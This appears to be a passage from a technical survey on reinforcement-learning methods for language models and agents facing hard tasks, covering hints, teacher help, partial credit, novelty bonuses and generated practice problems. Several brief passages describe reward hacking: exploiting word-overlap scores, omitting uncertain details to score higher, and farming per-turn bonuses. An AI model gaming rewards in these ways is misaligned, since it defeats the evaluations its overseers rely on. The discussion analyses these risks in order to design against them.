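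In each of ten steps, the search moves an embedding partway toward that of a real token, because otherwise it could encode the correct answer in numbers that correspond to no text. The model then writes a new ending from the adjusted beginning. If the final answer is correct, the trainer converts the beginning back into tokens, joins it to the new ending and trains on the result.

With the smaller model, eight continuations produced at least one correct answer for about 40% of the problems. The new endings often included phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider". The steps are small enough that each original embedding keeps about two-thirds of its weight, so many tokens probably stay the same after conversion. When they do, the policy mainly learns to notice and recover from a mistake it has already made.

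The next table shows results after training only on the problems with no success in 32 attempts, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Method | One attempt | At least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Untrained | 16.1% | 46.7% |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO, groups of 8 | 14.7% | 44.8% |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO, groups of 16 | 17.7% | 50.7% |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO with LatentRevise | 18.1% | 53.5% |
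| 8 billion | Untrained | 18.2% | 64.4% |
| 8 billion | GRPO, groups of 8 | 19.4% | 62.8% |
| 8 billion | GRPO, groups of 16 | 21.0% | 58.9% |
| 8 billion | GRPO with LatentRevise | 22.6% | 65.1% |

For the smaller model, training took 5.8 hours with GRPO and groups of eight, 7.2 hours with LatentRevise, and 9.6 hours with groups of 16. LatentRevise also scored higher than DAPO on the full set of problems, by 0.6 points on a single attempt with the smaller model and 4.8 points with the larger one.

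The model could probably solve many of the selected problems occasionally, since with a pass rate of 0.01 it would still fail 32 attempts in a row 72% of the time. The gain from groups of 16 suggests that ordinary sampling could still solve some of them. LatentRevise's 40% is much higher than the 8% expected from eight fresh attempts at a pass rate of 0.01, but it doesn't establish that the method can solve problems far beyond the model's ability.

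The method also needs the correct answer before it can revise anything. When Guo, Han and colleagues removed the part of the search that aims at this answer, the smaller model's success rate over 32 attempts fell from 53.5% to 39.6%, below the untrained model's. A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, especially when the search has steered the text toward that answer.

All of these tests used mathematics, where the model wrote every token that LatentRevise changes. A failed agent run also contains text from the environment. Changing that text could make the corrected run describe the environment incorrectly, for example by placing an egg in a fridge that was empty.

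## Hints, teachers and demonstrations

Besides the correct answer that LatentRevise uses, outside help can include the beginning of a known solution, advice from a stronger model, or steps that another agent took. This help can make a nearly hopeless task useful for training. If a hint raises the pass rate from 0.001 to 0.3, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures rises from 0.8% to 94%. But the policy won't have the hint once deployed, so what it learns with the hint has to carry over to the task without it.

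### POPE: the beginning of a known solution

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, give the model the first part of a written solution and let it finish. The name stands for Privileged On-Policy Exploration. They count a problem as hard only if the untrained model fails all of 128 rollouts, each up to 32,000 tokens long. They collected 256 such mathematics problems for a 4-billion-parameter model and trained it as follows:

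1. Take a written solution to each problem, such as one by a human expert.
2. Cut the solution at several evenly spaced points and let the untrained model continue from each. Keep the shortest beginning from which it succeeds at least once. If it never succeeds, use a random beginning shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. Put the beginning in the prompt, with an instruction to study it and continue from where it stops.
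4. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided versions of the problems, with eight rollouts each.

The update covers only the text that the model writes, so the model never learns to imitate the solution's own words.

Qu and colleagues explain the transfer in two parts. First, the model learns from guided rollouts how to finish from a good intermediate position, so an unguided attempt only has to reach such a position. In the earlier two-halves example, if the policy's success rate on the second half rises from 10% to 90%, the pass rate on the whole task rises from 1% to 9%, and the chance of a mixed group of eight rises from 8% to 53%. Second, models that reason at length often go back over earlier steps, so guided rollouts also pass through positions close to the start, which an unguided rollout could plausibly reach.

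To test the second part, they told the model not to repeat or paraphrase anything from the partial solution. It then solved more of the guided problems but fewer of the unguided ones, as their explanation predicts.

The table shows success rates. The first two columns of results are for the hard training problems, and the last two are for single attempts at new competition problems.

| Training | Hard, 1 attempt | Hard, 16 attempts | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
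|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems, GRPO | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems, POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems, GRPO | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems, POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |
| Imitating the full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |

The model could already solve some of the hard problems, but only rarely. If it solves a problem 0.5% of the time, it will fail 128 attempts in a row about half the time, and plain GRPO found enough successes to reach 13.6% without any guidance. POPE's clearest gain is in the number of different problems solved. With 16 attempts at each problem, the model solved about 25 more of the 256 than it did after plain GRPO.

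Adding easy problems without guidance badly hurt learning on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, in which updates favour tasks that already earn rewards and hold back progress on the rest. Hard problems also made up only a fifth of the mixed training pool, which may explain part of the drop. An entropy bonus and a higher upper clipping limit each raised entropy sharply without making more of the hard problems solvable.

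### The mismatch between guided and unguided attempts

POPE keeps the hint, a partial solution, in the prompt when it computes the update. A trainer could instead remove the hint first, so that the policy learns to act well without it. Removing it creates a problem with the importance ratio, which compares a token's probability in the update with its probability when the policy sampled it.

Suppose an ALFWorld prompt includes the hint that the egg is in the third cabinet. The agent opens that cabinet with probability 0.9 when it has the hint and 0.001 when it doesn't. If the trainer removes the hint before computing the update, the ratio of the command's probabilities without and with the hint is 0.001/0.9, or about 0.0011. A success then reinforces the command at about a thousandth of normal strength, so the agent learns almost nothing about the decision it needed help with.

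The trainer could omit the ratio, as R3L does when it removes the model's own diagnosis from the prompt. The update then has full strength but no longer estimates how to improve unguided performance. In this example, it might teach the agent to open the third cabinet in every house.

Small differences in token probability also compound over a long answer. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% less likely without the hint, the whole answer is about 23,000 times less likely. Each token's ratio is 0.99, well inside GRPO's clipping limits, so the token-by-token correction barely adjusts for the mismatch.

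Weighting each whole answer to correct for the hint would remove the bias but also most of the signal. If a hint raises the pass rate from 0.0001 to 0.5, the correct weights for the successful rollouts average 0.0001/0.5, or 1/5,000. The trainer would estimate the gradient more precisely, but the gradient would still be tiny.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure the mismatch as *hint reliance*:

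$$\ell(\tau)=\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x,h)-\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)$$

where x is the task, h is the hint and τ is a rollout. They prove that if the average reliance of the correct guided rollouts is ℓ̄ and the guided pass rate is p_h, the unguided pass rate satisfies

$$p\ \ge\ p_h\,e^{-\bar\ell}$$

With a guided pass rate of 0.5, the unguided pass rate is guaranteed to be at least 0.18 if average reliance is 1, but only at least 0.0002 if it is 8. By the same inequality, raising a pass rate from 0.0001 to 0.5 requires a reliance of at least 8.5, so a hint that raises the pass rate this much on a nearly impossible task cannot also have low reliance.

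### Hints that leave the work to the model

Xia and colleagues' method, HiLL, trains a second model to write the hints. When all of a problem's rollouts fail, this model is given the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and proposes several hints. The policy then retries the problem with each hint. The hint writer receives a higher reward when a hint is likely to produce a mix of correct and incorrect attempts, and when the correct answers depend less on the hint. If a problem needs factoring, for example, correct answers would usually depend less on a suggestion to try factoring than on the factored expression itself.

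In practice, HiLL divides reliance by the length of the answer so that long answers don't look worse just for being long. The guarantee applies only to total reliance, though, and 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens. Like POPE, HiLL keeps the hint in the prompt during the update, so the data are on-policy for the guided task and the importance ratios stay close to 1. The gain on the unguided task still depends on transfer from the guided one.

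*Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents HINT, which first samples a group of rollouts without a hint. If they all fail, it samples another group with a general hint about strategy that contains no part of the solution, then removes the hint before the update. Because the hint is abstract, the resulting answers should be more probable without it than answers sampled with part of the solution. HINT also gives a group less weight when many of its tokens fall outside the clipping range or when their probability ratios vary widely.

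In methods that revealed parts of the solution, the share of the training signal inside the clipping range fell to about 20%, whereas under HINT it stayed closer to plain GRPO's level. With solution hints, training rewards rose quickly but accuracy on 500 test problems stayed flat, so a high reward earned with hints can be misleading.

On four mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.9% with HINT and 39.9% with GRPO. BREAD, which reveals part of the solution, also averaged 39.9%. GRPO with abstract hints but without HINT's special weighting averaged 42.1%, so most of the gain came from the hints. But the training set contained only problems that a 72-billion-parameter model had solved in all four of its attempts, which probably excluded the hardest ones.

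A trainer can also treat the revealed text as part of the rollout and train on it. *ADHint* (2025) follows earlier work in setting the sampling probability of each revealed token to 1, because the policy did not sample it. The importance ratio is then the policy's current probability for the token. A step that has a very low probability under the policy therefore gets very little weight, like the command to open the third cabinet.

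### Withdrawing a teacher's help

Another way to close the gap is to reduce the help as the policy improves. Zhu and Han tested this in *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (September 2026) on problems that ordinary training had largely failed to teach. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 64 attempts at each of 2,000 competition problems, and it never solved 147 of them. After 1,200 steps of GRPO on the full set, the model still failed all eight new attempts on more than 75% of the 147. Eight attempts are a weaker test than 64, so the model may have learned to solve some of these problems occasionally.

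A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then wrote a step-by-step solution to each of the 147 problems. Revealing more of these steps made success much more likely.

| Share of the solution revealed | At least one success in 8 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| 25% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 75% | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

The teacher itself failed on 11 problems. Zhu and Han dropped these and kept the 128 with the shortest combined text. Their method, Monotone Frontier Curriculum (MFC), sets a limit on the help for each problem:

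1. Start with the limit at the full number of steps in the teacher's solution.
2. At each visit, reveal a random number of steps between zero and the limit.
3. Sample eight rollouts and make an ordinary GRPO update, with the revealed steps in the prompt.
4. If at least half the rollouts succeed, lower the limit to the number of steps just revealed. A failure never raises it.

With an eight-step solution, the model gets no help on one visit in nine at first, on one in four once the limit on help is three steps, and on every visit once the limit reaches zero. An older method, AdaBack, also raises a minimum amount of help after failures, so the amount can settle at a moderate level. By the end of training, the model got no help on about 60% of visits under MFC, compared with 40% under AdaBack.

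The table gives results without hints. The second results column covers 22 other problems that the untrained model had failed 64 times, and the last covers 90 AIME problems.

| Training | Problems used | Average of nine benchmarks | Unsolved test problems, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.8% | 0.6% | 57.8% |
| GRPO | 2,000 | 44.3% | 23.9% | 60.0% |
| Imitating the teacher | 128 | 39.8% | 13.6% | – |
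| AdaBack | 128 | 45.8% | 29.5% | 66.7% |
| MFC | 128 | 47.3% | 31.8% | 70.0% |

With 256 attempts, MFC solved nine more AIME problems at least once than GRPO did, which suggests that MFC did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. A 0.6-billion-parameter model also did better with MFC, averaging 34.0% against 31.3% with GRPO.

Zhu and Han emphasize that MFC used about a sixteenth as many problems as GRPO, but it used no fewer rollouts. If the batch size of 128 counts problems, both runs sampled about 1.2 million rollouts, so MFC made about 9,600 attempts at each of its 128 hard problems, while GRPO made about 600 at each of its 2,000. They did not run plain GRPO on the hard problems alone, so the comparison doesn't separate the teacher's help from the extra attempts. Extra attempts can matter, since GRPO learned a good deal from hard problems alone in POPE's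 experiments.

### Advice for software agents

Zhu and Han tested only mathematics and science questions with single answers. Da, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-RLVR*, gave software-repair agents advice from a stronger model. The policy, a 72-billion-parameter model, first tries to fix a reported bug, and unit tests check the result. If the fix fails, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads the bug report, the correct patch and the error messages, then writes a short plan, an explanation of what went wrong, and the likely location of the bug. The policy tries again with this advice.

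The trainer pairs each successful attempt with a failed, unguided attempt at the same task, then uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to make the successful attempt more probable relative to the failed one. The published algorithm conditions each pair on the original bug report without the advice, and DPO has no importance ratio to correct for the difference. The training set also includes some attempts by Claude itself.

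Putting the bug's location in the prompt raised the policy's success rate on the 817 training tasks only from 16.9% to 20.3%. The effect on SWE-bench Verified was also modest.

| Training | Success, one attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4% |
| Imitating guided successes | 16.8% |
| Imitating unguided successes | 20.8% |
| DPO without guidance | 19.8% |
| DPO with guidance | 22.4% |

Most of the 13-point improvement therefore came from the training itself rather than the guidance. The guidance added 2.6 points, or 13 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. That is less than the standard deviation of about 3.6 points that Da and colleagues report for the guided model. With 32 attempts, the gap was 4.2 points (38.4% against 34.2%). Imitation worked worse with guided attempts than without them, and Da and colleagues suspect that the model had come to depend on the guidance.

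They completed only one round of training, on attempts collected in advance, so the results don't show whether guidance would help more if the policy kept collecting new attempts as it improved.

### Borrowing another agent's steps

*RAPO* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adds outside help in the middle of a rollout. The researchers first ran a trained 14-billion-parameter agent on the training questions and stored the steps of its best runs, each consisting of reasoning, a tool call and the tool's response. From the second step of an assisted rollout onward, the policy writes the next step itself half the time. Otherwise, the trainer inserts the stored step whose preceding history most resembles the current one, and the policy continues from there.

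The update trains only on the policy's own tokens, not the inserted ones, and gives them extra weight because there are fewer of them. RAPO also rewards insertions that reduce the policy's uncertainty, especially when that uncertainty was high. Each group includes ordinary rollouts as well as assisted ones, so the policy also practises without help. But if the assisted rollouts succeed more often, the ordinary failures get larger penalties than they would in a group of only ordinary rollouts.

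The table shows average scores on five sets of questions that require searching.

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | ARPO | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 26.9 | 26.4 | 29.6 | 35.8 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 30.0 | 32.7 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.7 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 36.9 |

RAPO beat ARPO, which branches at uncertain points, by about two to six points on these questions and by one to two points on mathematics with Python. The mathematics averages for the three older methods are the same as those in the ARPO paper, so Zhang and colleagues may have copied these scores instead of rerunning the methods.

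RAPO still beat GRPO when every inserted step was chosen at random from the store, so the relevance of the inserted steps can't explain the whole gain. Some of it may come from more varied rollouts or from RAPO's other changes to the reward and the weights.

Inserting a step is fairly safe when the tools only search or calculate, but in ALFWorld the stored response might describe another house.

### Small networks that explore first

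A language model is an expensive way to try thousands of moves in a simple game. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, leave the first stage to tiny neural networks that they call "scouts". Their method, SCOUT, has three stages:

1. Train a scout with about 10,000 parameters to play the game by trial and error. The scout sees only the state of the game and chooses directly from the possible moves.
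2. Convert the scout's games into text, with the reasoning left blank, and train the language model to imitate them.
3. Train the language model further with PPO, now asking it to reason before each move.

The third stage uses the model's own attempts, so it removes the mismatch left by imitation. The table shows scores for a 3-billion-parameter model. The average covers ten versions of six games. The scout scores are for networks trained with DQN, a standard method for learning the value of each move.

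| Game | Untrained | PPO alone | Scout | After imitation | After further PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku (4 × 4) | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Sokoban, two boxes | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Rubik's Cube (2 × 2), three turns | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

On Sudoku, imitation produced an agent that won often enough for PPO to learn from, and the final model did better than its scout. Even with a scout that scored only 0.55 after a tenth of the usual training time, the language model reached 0.98. On the Rubik's Cube, a weak scout that scored 0.34 led to a final score of 0.60.

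SCOUT used 9.6 GPU-hours on the Rubik's Cube, compared with 24 for PPO alone. The scout trained in about ten minutes on ordinary processors. Much of the saving came from shorter rollouts, because the model had first imitated moves without reasoning and so wrote less during PPO.

Imitation helped far more here than in POPE's mathematics experiments, where imitating written solutions lowered the AIME score from 48% to 34%, and even imitating a partial solution followed by the model's own successful ending lowered it to 38%. The mathematics model already had effective reasoning habits that the new text could disrupt, while the game model had few useful ones. Scouts also need a fast simulator, a compact description of the state and a short list of moves. These games have all three, but live websites and large code repositories usually don't.

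### Costs outside the rollout count

A count of training rollouts leaves out much of what these methods use.

| Method | Outside information | Additional work |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | Written solutions | 128 long rollouts to test each problem, then a search for a useful beginning |
| HiLL | Reference solutions | Training a second model, and a new group of rollouts for each valid hint |
| MFC | Solutions from a stronger model | 128,000 rollouts to find the unsolved problems, and 147 requests to the teacher |
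| Agent-RLVR | Correct patches and a stronger model's advice | Advice on failed attempts, and 817 software environments with tests |
| RAPO | Steps from a trained agent | Several complete runs of that agent on every training question |
| SCOUT | Games played by small networks | Training scouts for each game and converting their games into text |

These methods can require substantial extra compute. POPE can use up to 4.2 million tokens to test whether a single problem is hard, and it also has to test problems that turn out to be too easy. With groups of eight rollouts, trying four hints in HiLL raises the total for a failed problem from eight rollouts to 40. RAPO's reported 1.2-fold gain in training speed does not include the runs that fill its store of steps.

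HINT's comparison with GRPO is fairer because it includes the time spent on hints. In eight hours, HINT generated fewer rollouts than GRPO but 1,485 more usable ones. SCOUT's GPU-hours also cover all three of its stages.

The cost of human work is harder to estimate. Competition problems often come with published solutions, and fixed bugs in open-source projects come with their patches. For a new agent task, someone may have to write the solution first. Da and colleagues used Claude to generate advice because human advice would have cost too much. But a teacher model can only supply correct solutions to problems it can solve, so Zhu and Han had to leave out the 11 problems that theirs couldn't.

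## Partial credit, novelty bonuses and easier practice tasks

A hint changes the policy's input during a rollout. A trainer can instead change the score, so that failed rollouts no longer all earn zero, or change the task, so that some rollouts succeed.

### Partial credit for subgoals

In one rollout of the ALFWorld egg task, an agent might find the egg, heat it and run out of turns on the way to the countertop. In another, it might never find the egg. An outcome reward gives both rollouts zero. A reward of one third each for finding, heating and placing the egg gives the first 0.67 and the second 0, so the policy can learn from the difference even though both rollouts failed.

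As with the 0.1-point penalty for invalid commands, the size of the partial reward makes no difference when only one rollout in an all-fail group earns it, because GRPO gives that rollout the same advantage as the only success in another group. Making the partial reward small limits its influence only in groups that also contain a success.

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, built 1,170 tasks for computer agents around partial credit. For each task, a program generates the correct final state, such as a clean database of a shop's sales, and then damages the files the agent will receive. Since the program knows every correct intermediate state, it can score the agent's files after each turn:

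$$\Phi(s)=\sum_v w_v\,\tilde c_v(s)$$

Here v is a subgoal and w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The term c̃ is the lowest score among the subgoal and everything it depends on, so the agent gets no credit for a sales total computed from data it hasn't cleaned. A rollout's reward is 0.25 times its final progress, Φ, plus 1 if it passes the final check.

In one group of eight rollouts, an outcome reward would have given every rollout zero, but their progress scores differed. Five ran out of tokens, two submitted an incomplete database, and one built a complete database but never submitted it.

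Hu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the smallest versions of their tasks and tested it on 18 long tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark.

| Reward in training | Average graded score | Solved at least once in 5 attempts | GPU-hours per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 6% | – |
| Outcome only | 0.25 | 6% | 16.7 |
| Outcome, plus progress paid at every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 9.7 |
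| Outcome, plus changes in progress | 0.29 | 11% | 9.0 |

Outcome-only training brought no improvement here, while progress rewards raised the graded score and cut the time per step by 46%. Steps were probably faster because there were fewer uniform groups to replace. But the difference between 6% and 11% is a single task, two instead of one. With a much larger model, training raised single-attempt success on part of Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 29% to 37%, while the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts stayed at 56%. Training mostly made that model more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

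Scoring the files generates no tokens, whereas the dense rewards in Singh and colleagues' equal-token test used many tokens on sampled continuations. The effort goes into designing the scorers, because each kind of task needs its own. Hu and colleagues accepted a task only if 14 attempts to game the score all earned zero. A trainer can't build such a scorer for a task whose correct intermediate states nobody knows.

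### Progressive Reward Shaping

Simpler kinds of partial credit need less preparation. Su, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Agentic RL with Progressive Reward Shaping and Value-based Sampling Policy Optimization*, trained agents that answer questions with search tools. Their Progressive Reward Shaping (PRS) adds up rewards for three stages:

1. **Process:** −1 if the software can't read one of the tool calls, 0 if it can read the calls but not the final answer, and 1 if it can read everything.
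2. **Format:** 0.1 if the agent put each part of its output inside the right tags.
3. **Answer:** between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the wording matches the reference answer. The agent can earn this part only with a process reward of 1.

Su and colleagues use a language model to judge whether a long answer is factually grounded, and count its wording only if the answer passes. They added the judge because models learn to exploit scores based on word overlap.

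With a pass-or-fail reward, about 60% of the tasks in each batch gave no learning signal. PRS greatly reduced that share, but accuracy hardly changed.

| Model and questions | Pass-or-fail reward | PRS |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, short answers | 33.9% | 34.8% |
| 7 billion, short answers | 38.6% | 39.0% |
| 8 billion, long answers | 51.8% | 52.5% |
| 14 billion, long answers | 72.6% | 73.0% |

The long-answer test had 334 questions, so the last gain is only one or two questions. Factual grounding, which the judge rewards directly, improved more. The share of answers free of invented facts rose from 68.7% to 83.9% with the 8-billion-parameter model and from 89.3% to 90.8% with the larger one.

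Accuracy rose only slightly, so much of the new signal was probably about tool calls and tags. Once every rollout gets these right, only the answer score can differ between rollouts, and on a hard question it may be zero for all of them.

The answer score can also reward the wrong thing. If the reference is "April 1912", the published formula gives 0.37 to "April" and 0 to "May 1912". An agent that is unsure of the year can score higher by leaving it out.

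Su and colleagues also tested a substitute for dynamic sampling that needs no new rollouts. It replaces uniform groups with copies of mixed groups already in the batch, favouring harder tasks, and limits how much weight a repeated group can gain. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.9%, but the share of answers free of invented facts fell from 90.8% to 87.5%.

### Collecting partial credit without finishing

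Rewarding an agent at every turn can discourage it from finishing. If an ALFWorld agent earned a third of a point for each turn it held the egg, it would score highest by holding the egg for all 50 turns. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer runs. When Hu and colleagues rewarded progress at every turn, rollouts grew longer, and more of them ran out of room before the agent submitted.

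A bonus given only once prevents this accumulation but can still change which strategy receives the most reward on average. Under Hu and colleagues' reward, a rollout that passes receives 1.25 and a failed one receives at most 0.25. Suppose a cautious strategy always reaches 80% progress but never passes, while a bold one passes 10% of the time and otherwise makes no progress. The cautious strategy averages 0.20 and the bold one 0.125, so training favours the cautious strategy even though it never passes.

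*Potential-based shaping* removes this risk. It adds the following reward to each step from state s to state s′:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where Φ, the *potential*, estimates how close a state is to the goal and γ is the discount on later rewards. The agent gains when it makes progress and pays when it loses progress. As *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains, this leaves the best policy unchanged only if the potential is zero once the episode has ended. The agent then has to pay back whatever partial credit it holds. With γ at 1, the failed egg run that earned 0.67 for finding and heating the egg loses 0.67 at the end and finishes with zero.

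This guarantee holds even if the potential is a poor estimate of progress, so a trainer can let a language model write it. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) does this by having a model define subtasks and a progress measure for each. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), the potential can also depend on the whole interaction history, as long as the shaping uses the same discount as the rest of the reward.

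This safe form, potential-based shaping, can help methods that learn a value for each step, such as PPO with its second network, but it can't help GRPO with all-fail groups. If each rollout's partial credit is subtracted again by the end, every failed rollout has the same total reward, and the group is uniform again. Hu and colleagues therefore let the agent keep its final partial credit, and accept that this changes the goal of training.

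### Rewarding novelty

A *novelty bonus* rewards the policy for reaching situations it has rarely seen, without requiring any progress toward the goal. A count-based bonus is typically proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s. The first visit to a room earns 1 and the fourth earns 0.5. A prediction-error bonus, which *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes as a measure of the agent's surprise, uses an extra network that makes a prediction about each state. The bonus is larger when the prediction is worse, because the network tends to be accurate only on familiar states.

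Count-based novelty bonuses work in a small maze but not in free text. Two long answers are almost never identical word for word, so almost every count stays at 1 and almost every rollout gets the same bonus. In ALFWorld, a trainer could count visits to rooms and cupboards instead, but in most environments someone would have to decide which differences matter. Prediction-error bonuses work better with a huge number of states, but the extra networks they require add considerable complexity when the policy is a large language model.

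Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, avoid both problems by measuring novelty in the model's own *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes while processing each token. Their method, RepExp, averages these lists over an answer to get a single vector h, then adds a bonus proportional to

$$h^\top\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{j=1}^{G}h_jh_j^\top\Big)^{-1}h$$

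The sum covers all the answers in the group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. If eight answers have the same vector of length 1, each gets a bonus of about 1/8. If seven have the same vector and the eighth's vector points in an unrelated direction, the seven get about 1/7 each and the eighth gets almost 1.

Under standard GRPO, even a tiny bonus in an all-fail group would give the unusual answer the same advantage as a lone success. The policy would move away from the repeated mistake and toward another wrong answer. The bonus also doesn't account for earlier groups, so the same unusual mistake can receive it again the next time the trainer draws the task.

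Tuyls and colleagues used RepExp to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. On AIME 2024, it solved as many problems with 80 attempts per problem as a GRPO-trained model did with 256. Given many attempts, the RepExp model succeeded at least as often as the untrained model, while the GRPO model succeeded less often. RepExp slightly reduced accuracy when the model had only a few attempts.

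A separate test without training used the same measure to pick varied answers from a large pool before checking them. On several benchmarks, a 14-billion-parameter model needed about half as many checks to find a correct answer. This saves scoring calls but not rollouts, since the model still has to generate the whole pool. Selection didn't help the weakest models and sometimes made their results worse. It also failed at high temperature, probably because the measure rates incoherent answers as novel too.

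*CDE* (2025) limits the risk of rewarding nonsense by capping its bonus at a fixed fraction of the answer's ordinary reward. Below that cap, the bonus is larger for answers that were less probable under the policy. If failures score zero, they get no bonus, so the method can't produce a signal from a group in which every answer fails. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists several other recent bonuses for language models, including one based on prediction error and others based on differences in meaning between answers.

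### SPEAR: tool use first, past successes later

*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) introduces *SPEAR*, which gives an agent an extra reward for calling tools and reduces this reward as training proceeds. Unlike a novelty bonus, the reward doesn't depend on whether a call reveals anything new.

The team chose this schedule after two failed runs with a 32-billion-parameter model that could run code while solving math problems. Without a tool reward, the model's early programs often crashed, and it soon stopped writing code. With a constant tool reward, it learned to use code but then made so many calls that it ran out of room for the final answer, and accuracy fell.

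Like EFRame, SPEAR has a replay buffer. It holds 2,048 past rollouts that did better than their group's average, and their weight in training starts small and grows. Since an old success may no longer be much better than average, SPEAR recalculates its advantage as its reward minus the median of recent group averages. A success that scored 1 when the median was 0.2 has an advantage of 0.8, which shrinks to 0.1 once the median reaches 0.9. SPEAR also leaves some overconfident tokens out of the update, because replaying a few early successes made entropy collapse.

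The table shows success rates with each part added to GRPO.

| Model | Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| 1.5 billion | + replay | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 1.5 billion | + replay and tool reward | 88.9% | 77.5% |
| 7 billion | GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| 7 billion | + replay | 90.6% | 83.4% |
| 7 billion | + replay and tool reward | 85.2% | 84.6% |

On ALFWorld, the tool reward seems to help the smaller model and hurt the larger one. But the 90.6% may be a copying error, because the scores for all six kinds of chore in that row are identical to those in the row for the smaller model trained with replay and GiGPO.

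SPEAR's gains were smaller over a stronger version of GRPO that already included several of DAPO's changes. With the smaller model, they were 8.6 points on ALFWorld and 13.9 on WebShop. With the larger model, they were 1.4 and 4.3 points. On mathematics with code, SPEAR raised the 32-billion-parameter model from 64.7% to 66.3% on AIME 2024 and from 54.0% to 60.1% on AIME 2025.

Replay needs no new rollouts, and the team estimates that SPEAR adds 10% to 25% to the computation. However, the buffer is of little use for a task until the policy has solved it once. Before then, only the tool reward encourages exploration, and it can lead agents to make many tool calls. Agents trained with SPEAR to answer questions by searching made about 14 calls per question. Their average accuracy was 2.2 points higher than an earlier search agent's with a 7-billion-parameter model (40.7% against 38.5%), but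 only 0.2 points higher with a 14-billion-parameter one (49.3% against 49.1%).

### Easier practice tasks

A *curriculum* starts with tasks the policy sometimes solves and adds harder ones as its pass rates rise. Verma used one to rescue the run that had earned no reward for 156 steps. Selecting tasks by predicted pass rate has a similar effect within a fixed pool, but it can't help if the pool has no tasks of the right difficulty.

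The trainer then has to make new tasks. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*, describe two systems that base them on a model's failures. WebRL creates new web tasks from those an agent failed, and SwS writes mathematics problems aimed at the model's persistent weaknesses. Hu and colleagues' task generators have a size setting, so the same program can produce a small version of a task for a weak model and a full-sized one for a strong model.

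#### Difficulty depends on the model and the token limit

Lu, Kumar and colleagues (*MagicBeanStalk*, 2026) first measured how much of a large mathematics collection was useful for training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They sampled eight answers to each of about 78,000 problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer. Only 12.2% of the problems gave a mix of correct and incorrect answers. The model failed every attempt on 6.3% and solved the rest every time.

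They then varied the token limit on 15,470 of these problems, excluding those that a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, always solved. Raising gpt-oss-120b's limit from 16K to 64K cut the share of problems with no success in eight attempts from 33.1% to 10.6%, so about two-thirds of the problems that had looked unsolvable were solvable with a higher limit. Switching between the two models at a fixed limit moved 32.3% of the problems into a different difficulty category.

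Before building easier tasks or obtaining hints, a trainer should check whether failed attempts are running out of tokens or, for an agent, turns. If every correct answer is longer than 16K tokens, 32 attempts limited to 16K tokens each will all fail, but eight attempts limited to 64K might succeed with the same total number of tokens.

#### Growing new problems from hard ones

The obvious way to make practice problems is to ask a strong model for variations on a hard one. Lu and colleagues found that the results were often shallow, such as the same problem with different numbers. Their method, MagicBeanStalk, takes the hard problem apart and builds a new one from similar pieces:

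1. Sample solutions from a set of strong teacher models until one reaches the known answer.
2. Have a teacher split the problem into up to three easier subproblems. Keep them only if seeing them solved helps at least one weaker model with the original problem.
3. Split the subproblems again in the same way, up to three levels deep.
4. Write harder variants of the simplest subproblems.
5. Combine the variants level by level, following the way the original pieces fitted together.
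6. Keep a finished problem only if the model being trained solves it in one to seven of eight attempts, with at least one correct answer that ends within the token limit.

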